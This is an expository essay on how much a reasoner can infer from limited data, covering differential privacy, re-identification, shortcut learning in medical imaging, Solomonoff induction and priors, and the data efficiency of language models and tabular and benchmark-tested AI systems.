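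Differential privacy guarantees that any one person's record will make little difference to the output of an analysis. Dwork and Roth state that nearly all the methods in their book provide this guarantee against adversaries with any amount of computing power. It also holds whatever other data the adversary has. But an adversary could still learn a good deal that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study, so the increase is not a breach under differential privacy. A reasoner could likewise learn from a differentially private survey of other villages that the nearest household often keeps the key, and apply the finding to a village that never took part. Differential privacy also doesn't protect facts that are available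 elsewhere, such as in a photograph of Mary with a cigarette.

The protection also weakens with repeated use. If the household tossed fresh coins and answered the same question ten times, ten yeses would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The protection also depends heavily on the ε that the publisher picks. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that researchers found Apple using an ε of 16 per day, where scholars usually accept about 1. Since the risk grows as e^ε, an ε of 16 is e¹⁵, or about three million, times worse than an ε of 1. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that vendors may promise that re-identification is impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the agency's advice on how to check such claims.

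### Thirty-three bits

Few records are protected in this way, and it takes little information to identify someone. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from the more than eight billion alive. Some common facts provide many of these bits. Knowing that someone lives in Paris, Texas, a town of about 26,000, provides about 18 bits, while knowing that they live in Paris, France, or its suburbs provides only about 9.

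Facts that don't identify a person individually can do so in combination. The United States has roughly 30,000 populated ZIP codes, and its residents have about 30,000 different dates of birth. With two sexes, there are about 1.8 billion possible combinations for about 340 million people, so most of the combinations that occur belong to only one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public voter records to find a Massachusetts governor's medical file in a supposedly anonymous dataset. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that lists of films watched or places visited are even harder to anonymize, because they may contain hundreds of entries for each person.

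*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology think tank ITIF, does not dispute the arithmetic but objects to the way campaigners use the figure. It argues that recognising that two records belong to the same person is different from knowing that the person is Bob, which requires another source that connects the details with a name. A favourite colour identifies someone only if there is a list of names and favourite colours and no one else on it likes the same one. The objection is correct, and it goes further for local conditions, because 33 bits can determine who a person is without providing any information about what is in that person's kitchen drawer.

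### Information that nobody had noticed

In several cases, ordinary records have turned out to contain far more information than people get out of them. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, recovered sound from silent video. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, and the researchers filmed a crisp packet, a glass of water and a potted plant while music or speech was playing. According to MIT News' *Extracting audio from visual information*, the surfaces moved by about a tenth of a micrometre, or five thousandths of a pixel in a close-up.

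Even a movement that small changes the colour of some pixels. Where a blue area meets a red one, a pixel on the boundary records purple, and it turns slightly bluer when the blue area advances by a tiny fraction of the pixel's width. The researchers combined many such changes across a crisp packet, which they had filmed through soundproof glass from 15 feet away, and recovered intelligible speech. Davis told MIT News that people hadn't realized this information was there.

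The method works only if the camera has captured the vibrations. The frame rate normally has to exceed the frequency of the sound, so in some experiments the team used a high-speed camera that took 2,000 to 6,000 frames a second. An ordinary camera at 60 frames a second gave a less clear result, but one that might still reveal how many people were speaking and whether a speaker was a man or a woman. This was possible only because most digital sensors read out one row of pixels after another, so each frame contains many slightly different moments. Old silent films have no such rows and run at 12 to 26 frames a second, and Davis and colleagues do not believe these films contain enough visual information for the technique. A superintelligence could probably get more out of the 60-frames-a-second video than the researchers did, but it could not recover vibrations that the film did not record.

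Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a stronger example, because doctors had been examining retinas since the mid-nineteenth century. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ophthalmologists knew of no sign that would let them tell a patient's sex from the retina, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they do no better than chance.

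*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the result with software that needs no programming. The model was right about 86.5% of the people in its main test. Fano's inequality converts this accuracy into a lower bound on the information in the photographs. Before the model sees a photograph, the uncertainty about a patient's sex is almost exactly 1 bit, and an error rate of 13.5% means that at most h(0.135) ≈ 0.57 bits can remain afterwards. The photographs must therefore contain at least 0.42 bits about a patient's sex, because the data-processing inequality rules out the model having added any. The doctors' failure did not set an upper limit on what the photographs contained.

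### Shortcuts in knee X-rays

A successful prediction shows that a dataset contains information, but not that the connection it relies on will hold elsewhere. Researchers at Dartmouth Health and a veterans' hospital in Vermont demonstrated this by training models on knee X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray would not be expected to show. Murphy reports in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* that the models reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

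*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* discusses the result alongside the danger that networks find patterns even in random numbers. That danger is real, but such patterns disappear when someone tests the model on patients outside its training data. The researchers quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* blame shortcuts, which are patterns that go along with the answer in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the question. They deny both that the predictions were mere chance and that knees hold a hidden truth about beer.

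A made-up example shows how a shortcut works. Suppose that half the X-rays come from a clinic where 70% of patients drink beer and half from one where 30% do. The two clinics' machines produce slightly different shades of grey. A model that learns to recognise the machines will be right about beer 70% of the time, including on new patients from the same clinics, because each image contains about 0.12 bits of information about whether the patient drinks beer. In another city, where most drinkers go to the clinic with the other machine, the same model could be right only 30% of the time.

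Real cases can be this crude. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions hip-fracture data in which the scanner's identity predicted the label perfectly, and models that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain doctors had already put in to treat it.

The retinal result has held up better on new data. When Korot and colleagues tried their model on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, still far above chance. Most of the loss was among patients with disease at the centre of the retina, for whom the model was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the others. However, the people in the original data were also British, and the researchers could not rule out that some appeared in both sets. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed population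 of clinic patients. The predictions also have some basis in anatomy. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas reflect more green and blue light and have a more oval optic disc, and one artery runs closer to the centre.

A distant reasoner can use a shortcut correlation as long as it is asking about the population the data came from. The grey shade of an X-ray, for example, would be legitimate evidence about which of those osteoarthritis patients drink beer. The reasoner risks error when it applies the correlation to a place where it has no known answers to check its predictions against.

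## What a prior can add to the data

After seeing the footpath in the photograph, one reasoner was 21% sure that the house in view held the key, while another was 57% sure because it had learned from other villages. A reasoner that has not yet learned anything needs another source for its first probabilities. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method for choosing them. Yudkowsky used this method, called Solomonoff induction, as his standard when he judged how much evidence people waste.

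The method treats every hypothesis as a computer program. The reasoner writes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s and picks a programming language. It then considers every program whose output begins with that string, whatever the program goes on to print afterwards. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the weights:

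P(next bit is 1 | data) = weight of programs that print 1 next / weight of programs that print 1 or 0 next

Suppose the data are 01010101. In some language, a program that repeats 01 forever takes 12 bits, and the shortest program that prints these eight digits and then a 1 takes 20. If these were the only two programs, their weights would be 256 to 1, and the probability that the next digit is a 0 would be 99.6%. The longer program keeps a small weight, so the mixture still allows for a 1.

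Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the weights by imagining someone who writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A program's weight is the chance that the tosses would produce it, which is 1 in 2¹² for a given 12-bit program. The mixture can also include programs that calculate probabilities, such as the chance of rain, weighted in the same way.

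No machine can do the whole calculation, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them. Solomonoff (2003) says in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the best anyone can do is find programs with a large total weight in the time available. A superintelligence could search much further than people can, but its result would still be an approximation.

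### A short law and a long list

Solomonoff induction limits how many errors a reasoner can make, and the simplest version of this guarantee has a short proof. Suppose that a program of L bits produces the data, and that the reasoner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. The programs' weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the reasoner is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit drop out, and they had at least half of the remaining weight. After E errors, at most 2^(−E) is left. The true program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−L), so the reasoner makes at most L errors, however long the sequence is.

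In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar result for processes that are partly random. Let q be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given everything so far, and m the probability that the reasoner gives it. Then, apart from a constant,

expected total of (m − q)² over all predictions ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K ≈ 0.35 K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The total stays below this figure even if the sequence never ends, so the typical error has to shrink quickly. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

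A law of nature produces sequences of that kind. If a law takes 300 bits to write down, the reasoner will make at most 300 wrong predictions about a process that follows it, even over a billion predictions. The bound doesn't limit when those errors occur. A reasoner that has settled on Newton's theory may predict how apples fall correctly for centuries, then make its next error on Mercury's orbit.

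If 10,000 yes-or-no facts about a town, such as whether each of its doors is locked tonight, are independent and evenly split, almost no list of them has a description much shorter than itself. K is therefore about 10,000, and the bound on the total squared error is about 3,466. A reasoner that learned nothing and gave a probability of 50% every time would have a squared error of 0.25 on each fact, or 2,500 in all. This is below the bound, so the guarantee holds even if the reasoner learns nothing from the list. No better method exists for such facts, since any method of guessing would get 5,000 of them wrong on average.

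Facts about a town are partly connected. People on one street may lock their doors after a burglary, so a reasoner that knows about the burglary needs fewer bits to infer which doors are locked. The amount of data it needs therefore depends on the compressed length of the list of facts. If 10,000 facts follow from 3,000 independent ones and some known rules, the reasoner needs about 3,000 bits about the town.

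Past observations can also shorten the description of future ones. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture that takes a million bits to describe and appears again and again. The original bound allows about a million errors. After the picture has appeared once, the bound on future errors allows very few, because an instruction to copy the picture is enough to describe the rest of the sequence. Solomonoff describes the opposite case, in which a system has answered many questions about algebra and suddenly faces questions about linguistics. A program that can answer both is much longer than one that can answer only the algebra questions, so the bound permits large errors again. A reasoner that moves to a new town can reuse the general regularities it has already learned, as in the first example, but the door locks are new to it, as linguistics was to Solomonoff's system.

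### Which planet, which town and which camera

Even a reasoner that knows every law of physics has to work out where it is. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything predicts nothing for an observer until it also specifies that observer's place in the world. He illustrates this with a very short theory, the string formed by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). This string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of the visible universe. Using the string for predictions requires knowing where that record begins, and the number that gives the position is as long as the record. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its own length plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer.

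In the real universe, an address is much shorter. Hutter notes that when astronomers moved the Earth from the centre of the world, it became one of eight planets, and picking one of eight takes three bits. If there are a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, picking out the Sun takes another 73. It takes about 49 bits to specify one square metre of the Earth's surface, 32 to specify one second in a century, and 15 to give the direction of a camera to within about a degree. The total is about 170 bits, roughly the size of 21 characters of ordinary computer text.

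However, an address does not specify what is there. To work out what is in a drawer from only its address and the laws of physics, a reasoner would have to calculate the whole history of the universe that led to that drawer. Tegmark (1996) argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the starting point might be very simple. On his account, tiny quantum fluctuations after the big bang grew into large differences, and all the possible outcomes exist together, including one in which the Earth forms a metre further north. A short program might describe the whole collection, but describing any one outcome takes an enormous amount of information. Similarly, the rule "toss a coin a billion times" fits on one line, but a record of the results takes a billion bits.

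Tegmark's argument assumes that every quantum outcome occurs. If only one occurs, at random, a description of the world still needs the information that specifies it. A published reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, asks whether physics deals with the information in the whole collection of outcomes or the information that appears within one. It adds that any set of data fits a family of neighbouring outcomes. For the village, that family could include outcomes in which different households hold the key.

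Readers of titotal's essay debated a related issue, the bits needed to describe "bridge rules", which are the part of a hypothesis that connects the physics of a universe with what an observer in it sees. One reader considered AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. The reader argued that the camera, planet and apple in a film of a falling apple would take far more bits to describe than Newton's law. Because every bit carries the same penalty, the reader expected AIXI to prefer hypotheses with more complicated laws and simpler bridge rules.

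An optimist replied that about a megabyte might cover the bridge rules and local conditions, on top of general relativity and quantum theory, and that a gigabyte of film showing an apple falling in a forest could plausibly be enough to learn all this. Another reader doubted that any feasible machine could search such hypotheses, since an ordinary computer cannot simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time. The optimist answered that a reasoner could look for symmetries and approximate models without simulating everything.

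Someone in the same discussion estimated that the laws would take less than a kilobyte. Even the optimistic estimate for the whole description is a megabyte, over a thousand times as much. All of these figures are guesses, but they suggest that nearly the whole description would consist of particulars. The megabyte would cover only what affects the film, so it would have to describe the tree behind the apple but could leave out the contents of a drawer in the nearest village.

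### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so Solomonoff's prior does too. The usual defence is a theorem that bounds this dependence. Suppose an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in a second language, takes 2,000 bits in the first. Then anything written in the second language needs at most 2,000 extra bits in the first, and the limit on errors rises by at most 2,000. That increase hardly matters over a billion predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

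Inferring a single local fact doesn't involve a long run of predictions. Finding the key among sixteen households takes four bits, and an allowance of 2,000 bits is five hundred times that. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for any short sequence, somebody could choose a language that predicts any given continuation. A language might, for instance, have a one-letter command for "the seventh house has the key". Even a language that wasn't chosen to favour a house would probably have a shorter code for house 1 than for house 11, and renumbering the street would change which house it favoured. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to laws, but it gives no reason to suspect one household rather than another.

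Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" programming language that would exclude those with peculiar commands. One attempt ranked languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution.

Leike and Hutter also show that a bad prior can harm an agent that acts far more than a reasoner that only predicts. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows one particular plan, but never rewards it again if it departs from that plan. While AIXI follows the plan, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so nothing it observes can be evidence against the threat. It departs from the plan only if it expects very little reward from following it. In a task that rewards correct predictions, such an agent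 could go on getting only a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half.

These priors are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say, and an agent that explores deliberately can avoid some of the problems they cause. But an agent that could find the spare key by knocking on a door would never knock if its prior led it to expect disaster from doing so.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready seems to show that no prior is better than any other. As Rathmanner and Hutter summarise it, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible sets of data.

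For example, suppose a reasoner has checked ten villages, found that the nearest household held the key in every one, and must now predict the eleventh. Of the 2¹¹ possible sequences of eleven yes-or-no answers, two begin with ten yeses, one ending in yes and the other in no. If all sequences are equally probable, the chance of another yes is 50%, so predicting "yes" will do no better on average than predicting "no".

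Giving every sequence the same probability amounts to a firm belief that the villages have nothing to do with one another, so a reasoner who does this can't learn about one village from the others. Rathmanner and Hutter use black and white balls drawn from an urn to compare this with another prior meant to be neutral, which treats every proportion of black balls as equally probable. A reasoner with that prior can learn from the draws. After s successes in n draws, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which for the villages gives 11/12, or 92%.

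The theorem averages over worlds that are almost all noise, so it doesn't show that every method does equally well in the actual world. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that our world is highly structured, and they call the theorem's assumption absurd for ordinary purposes, since someone who has seen only black ravens should not think the next one is just as likely to be white.

Their reply works for regularities but is weaker for whatever is left after a reasoner has used all the regularities it knows. If the door locks in a town are independent and evenly split, the theorem's assumption is true of them, and no method of predicting them will do better than another. Both sides of the dispute about local conditions can accept the theorem, because it doesn't determine how much of a town is structure and how much is noise.

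### When different priors lead to the same answer

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that different priors often lead to nearly the same predictions after enough shared data. If two reasoners watch the same stream of data, and the second gives some probability to everything the first thinks possible, then the first should be certain that the second's probabilities for everything still to come will approach its own in the long run. Solomonoff's mixture gives some weight to every computable process. Rathmanner and Hutter use the theorem to show that the mixture's forecasts will converge on the true probabilities if any such process generates the data.

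The key shows what this means for finite data. The two reasoners in the village started at 25% and 1/16, or odds of 1:3 and 1:15. The footpath was four times as likely if the house held the key, so it multiplied both odds by four, and any further independent clue of the same strength would do so again:

| Clues | Reasoner that knows other villages | Reasoner with sixteen equal chances |
|---|---|---|
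| 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The first reasoner's odds stay five times the second's throughout, and their probabilities converge only because both approach 100%. After five clues the choice of prior hardly matters, but the photograph supplied only one, and after one clue the prior determines whether the reasoner thinks this house probably has the key.

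The theorem also covers only predictions about future data in the stream. Two reasoners that look at satellite photographs for years may come to agree about every future photograph. If nothing in the photographs depends on who has the key, they could still disagree about who has it as much as they did on the first day. If one of them gave the true answer zero probability at the start, no evidence would change its mind, because Bayes' rule updates the prior by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

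### A prior learned from human records

The strongest reply for the optimists is that a realistic AI would already have a prior suited to this world, because it would have learned from an enormous body of human writing, pictures and measurements before anyone asked it about a village.

Solomonoff suggests building such knowledge into the programming language by adding short commands for concepts that are likely to be useful. With commands for "village", "pump" and "spare key", the true description of a village becomes shorter, which lowers the limit on errors. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two other ways to include background knowledge, which they consider nearly equivalent. The reasoner can measure the length of each hypothesis without counting the background knowledge it uses, or it can put that knowledge before the new data and predict how the combined sequence continues. If the background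 is all of science, the combined sequence is very long, so the original choice of language has little influence.

This largely removes the worry about strange languages. It also reduces the complexity that bridge rules add, because an AI that has learned about cameras, planets and apples doesn't have to invent those concepts to explain a film.

A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, does something similar in practice. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a statement to which the model assigns a 50% probability takes one bit, and one to which it assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability takes about ten. Training raises the probability of the kinds of things people often write, so encoding them takes fewer bits.

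An older online argument about Yudkowsky's apple raised the question of who deserves credit for such a prior. One participant was impressed that a machine at Cornell had found conservation laws in measurements of moving objects, and said that a person working by hand would need years to do the same. Another objected that people had done most of the work by choosing the apparatus, measuring the positions and velocities, and telling the machine to look for quantities that stay constant. The critic concluded that a useful intelligence needs a strong prior favouring this universe. This is a fair point about how much the machine discovered alone, but it matters less for what a superintelligence could infer, because an AI that inherits the results of human work can use them without having produced them.

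Suppose that 8,000 of the town's 10,000 facts are typical, meaning that each holds in 99% of such towns. For example, the town has a baker, the school is shut on Sundays, and the pump house has a lock. A fact with a 99% probability has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so these 8,000 need only about 650 bits in total. The other 2,000 are still independent and equally likely to be true or false, so they need one bit each. A reasoner who already knows what such towns are like therefore needs about 2,650 bits for the whole list instead of 10,000, a reduction of nearly three quarters.

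These proportions are invented, and much of the dispute is about what they would be for a real place. A sceptic would point to the 2,000 facts the reasoner knows nothing about. An optimist would say that a better reasoner would find connections among them and move many into the other group. Both could be right about different towns, or about different kinds of fact in the same town.

An AI's training data may also include facts about the town in question, such as council minutes that name the keeper of the spare key. The AI may then recall who keeps the key, or who kept it when the minutes were written, instead of inferring it from other towns. A user might not be able to tell which the AI has done. Recall doesn't help if the council keeps no minutes, or if the key has changed hands since they were written.

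Where the AI has only the general pattern, it knows only what is typical. About 80 of the 8,000 typical facts will be false in this town, and the AI can't tell which from the prior alone. People also write more about some places than others, so a pattern that is common in the records may be less common in towns that nobody describes.

A strong prior also makes exceptions harder to notice. A reasoner that is 99% sure the pump house is locked needs evidence favouring an open door by 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits, just to reach even odds. The same evidence would make a reasoner that started with no opinion 99% sure the door was open. The first reasoner will be right far more often across a thousand towns, but it will need stronger evidence to recognise the one where somebody broke the lock last week.

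## How much data learning systems need

Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. It can refer to how much text or video developers need to train a model, or to how few examples the finished model needs for a new task. A system can be inefficient in training and efficient in use, like a linguist who spent twenty years learning ten languages and picks up the eleventh in a month. An AI might similarly learn a lot from a little data in an unfamiliar village, even though the learned prior that would help it comes from an enormous amount of text.

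### A child's words and a model's

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about 1.3 tokens to an English word. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. V4-Pro was therefore trained on over 600,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

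Estimates of how many words people encounter while growing up vary a lot. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites figures between 6 million and 60 million by the age of five, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age. Even the highest of these figures is less than a seventy-thousandth of the number of words in the model's training data.

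One objection is that the model learned programming and law from its 25 trillion words, while a three-year-old has only learned to talk. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares models and children on grammar. After training on about 230 billion words, Pythia-160M, a small open model, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A child has heard only about 100 million words by the age of 13.

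Much of Pythia's training text was probably unnecessary for learning grammar. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained a small model on 2.8 million tokens of conversation recorded in 20 families with young children. The model picked the grammatical sentence in 67% of pairs, though on a different test from Pythia's, with a limited vocabulary. It did no better than chance on questions about everyday world knowledge.

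Word counts also leave out most of what a child takes in. Children see and touch the things people are talking about, and adults answer their questions. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that recordings capture only part of this experience. A child is also born with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a language model usually starts from random numbers. A gap of several thousandfold is hard to dismiss, but nobody knows how much of it comes from a better way of learning and how much from richer data or a better start.

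Frank also found that children become more efficient at learning words as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. The analysis assumes that each time a child hears a word, the child gets a little closer to learning it, and fits this model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. If every hearing counted equally and children heard speech at a steady rate, doubling a child's age would double the odds that the child says a given word. In the fitted model, doubling the age raises the odds about 1,500-fold or more.

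Frank trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and they showed no such acceleration. Two possible causes of the acceleration in children are that their brains mature and that the words they already know help them work out new ones. Frank's statistical fit cannot determine how much each contributes.

### More computation on the same text

If children's advantage comes partly from how they learn, better training should get more out of the same text. Several groups have tested this by keeping the text fixed and increasing the computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web pages, roughly as many words as a teenager has heard. They judged each model by its loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to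 the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

The usual ways of using more computation, making more passes over the text or adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), soon stopped working. Beyond a certain point, the models began to memorise chance details of the training text, and their loss on new text rose. Kim and colleagues countered this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

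Kim and colleagues got better results still from ensembles, by training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different patterns, so the average can use patterns that a single model would miss. Three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an ensemble with an unlimited number of models was 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning.

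By extrapolation, the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble with no limit on the size or number of its models. In a more practical test, which involved extra training on mathematical text, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens beat the ordinary method on 73 billion.

By the data-processing inequality, this computation cannot have added information about the world, so the ordinary recipe had left a good deal of the information in the text unused. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's premise that learners learn much less than their data allow, although it concerns language models and not people.

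A public challenge called Slowrun sets a similar problem, with 100 million tokens and no limit on computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for it that borrows from Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many explanations of the data. Training every model in an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the method repeatedly pushes one model out of its current solution, lets it settle into another, and saves a copy each time. Each copy after the first few also learns from the predictions of the one before. Finally, the method gives more weight to the copies that together best predict a separate sample of text.

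| Method | Passes over the text | Loss | Data saving against the challenge's reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

The last two rows show the gains flattening. Nearly four times as many passes raised the saving only from 12 to 12.9.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured this kind of flattening for repeated and paraphrased text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and calculated how many fresh tokens each repeated or paraphrased one was worth. The first repeats are worth nearly as much as fresh text, but later ones add less and less, so the total approaches a ceiling:

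largest effective amount of text = D × (1 + R*)

Training on D tokens of text, repeated or paraphrased, can never be worth more than training on (1 + R*)D tokens of fresh text, where R* is a number estimated from experiments. If R* is 4, for example, 100 million tokens can never be worth more than 500 million, however often the model sees them. R* is smaller for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text per parameter. Other methods, such as ensembles, may have a higher ceiling.

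Other changes to training have helped less. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, blanked out random tokens in the input, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the text. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, trained models first on artificial data, such as nested brackets and simulated grids, and then on 100 million tokens of real text. With the same total computation, skipping the artificial data and making more passes over the real text gave a lower loss.

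*HRM-Text*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), changes both the design of a language model and the kind of text it learns from. Their model has a billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion distinct tokens, some of them more than once. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3.5 2B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 64.5% on MMLU and 53.0% on GSM8K.

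These scores overstate the saving in data. Wang and colleagues trained only on questions paired with answers, some of which were synthetic or rewritten, and the count of 40 billion excludes the text used to train the models that produced that material. They also trained a standard model of the same size on the same collection. Its GSM8K score rose from 48.4% to 75.1% when training concentrated on the answers and let the model process each question as a whole. Their new architecture raised the score to 84.5%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the training method. The new model scored lower on MMLU than several models trained on far more data, and Wang and colleagues accept that broad factual knowledge depends more on the amount of training data.

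### The part of the loss that no model removes

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fresh tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. As the model and its data grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the irreducible loss. This is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect predictor, because what came before doesn't settle what comes next.

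Suppose a letter about the village contains the words "the spare key is at number", followed by a number from 1 to 16. If neither the earlier text of the letter nor any other document helps predict the number, the best possible model gives each number a probability of 1/16. Its average loss on that token is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. A token that completes a familiar phrase may have almost no unavoidable loss. E is the average unavoidable loss per token over the whole text.

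If the council's minutes name the household, a model trained on them could predict the number. The loss on that token then counts toward B/D^β, because more data would remove it. Loss from local facts that nobody has recorded elsewhere, and that leave no clue in the text, counts toward E, which more data does not reduce.

Qin and colleagues estimate E at 1.35 for their text collection, with a 95% confidence range from 1.0 to 1.6. Since e^1.35 is about 3.9, a perfect model would on average be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about four equally likely tokens. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 600 million parameters.

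Not every fitted floor is a limit on intelligence. Kim and colleagues' 3.43 was a floor for single models trained in one way on 200 million tokens, and three small models together went below it. Xu and colleagues found that the usual formula fits poorly when fresh text is scarce, because it assumes that a shortage of text affects large and small models equally, when it affects large ones more. A fitted E may therefore include patterns that a better method could still learn. No model can go below the true entropy of the text, but nobody can measure that entropy directly.

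### Learning a new task from a few examples

TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, can handle a new task with little data because of its extensive earlier training. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. They generated each table's rows from a randomly drawn rule, hid some of the answers, and had the network predict them from the other rows. The finished model can take a small table it has never seen, such as one listing a few hundred houses, and fill in missing answers immediately, without further training.

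This amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, the nearest household held the key in all ten villages. Suppose the invented problems are districts, each with its own share of such villages, and the developers draw the shares uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. Among districts where the nearest household holds the key in the first ten villages, it also holds the key in the eleventh 11 times in 12.

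Training penalises the network by −ln p, and the average penalty is lowest when the network's probability matches that frequency. A well-trained network therefore outputs 92%, the figure that Bayes' rule gave for those villages, although nobody programmed the rule into it. The invented problems serve as the prior, so the accuracy of the answer depends on how closely they resemble the real problem.

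Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that TabPFN beat earlier methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, extended the method to tables of up to 50,000 rows.

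TabPFN is given its examples in a table, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI can collect its own examples. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The AI has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the AI uses compared with people, so slow trial and error lowers the score.

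The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

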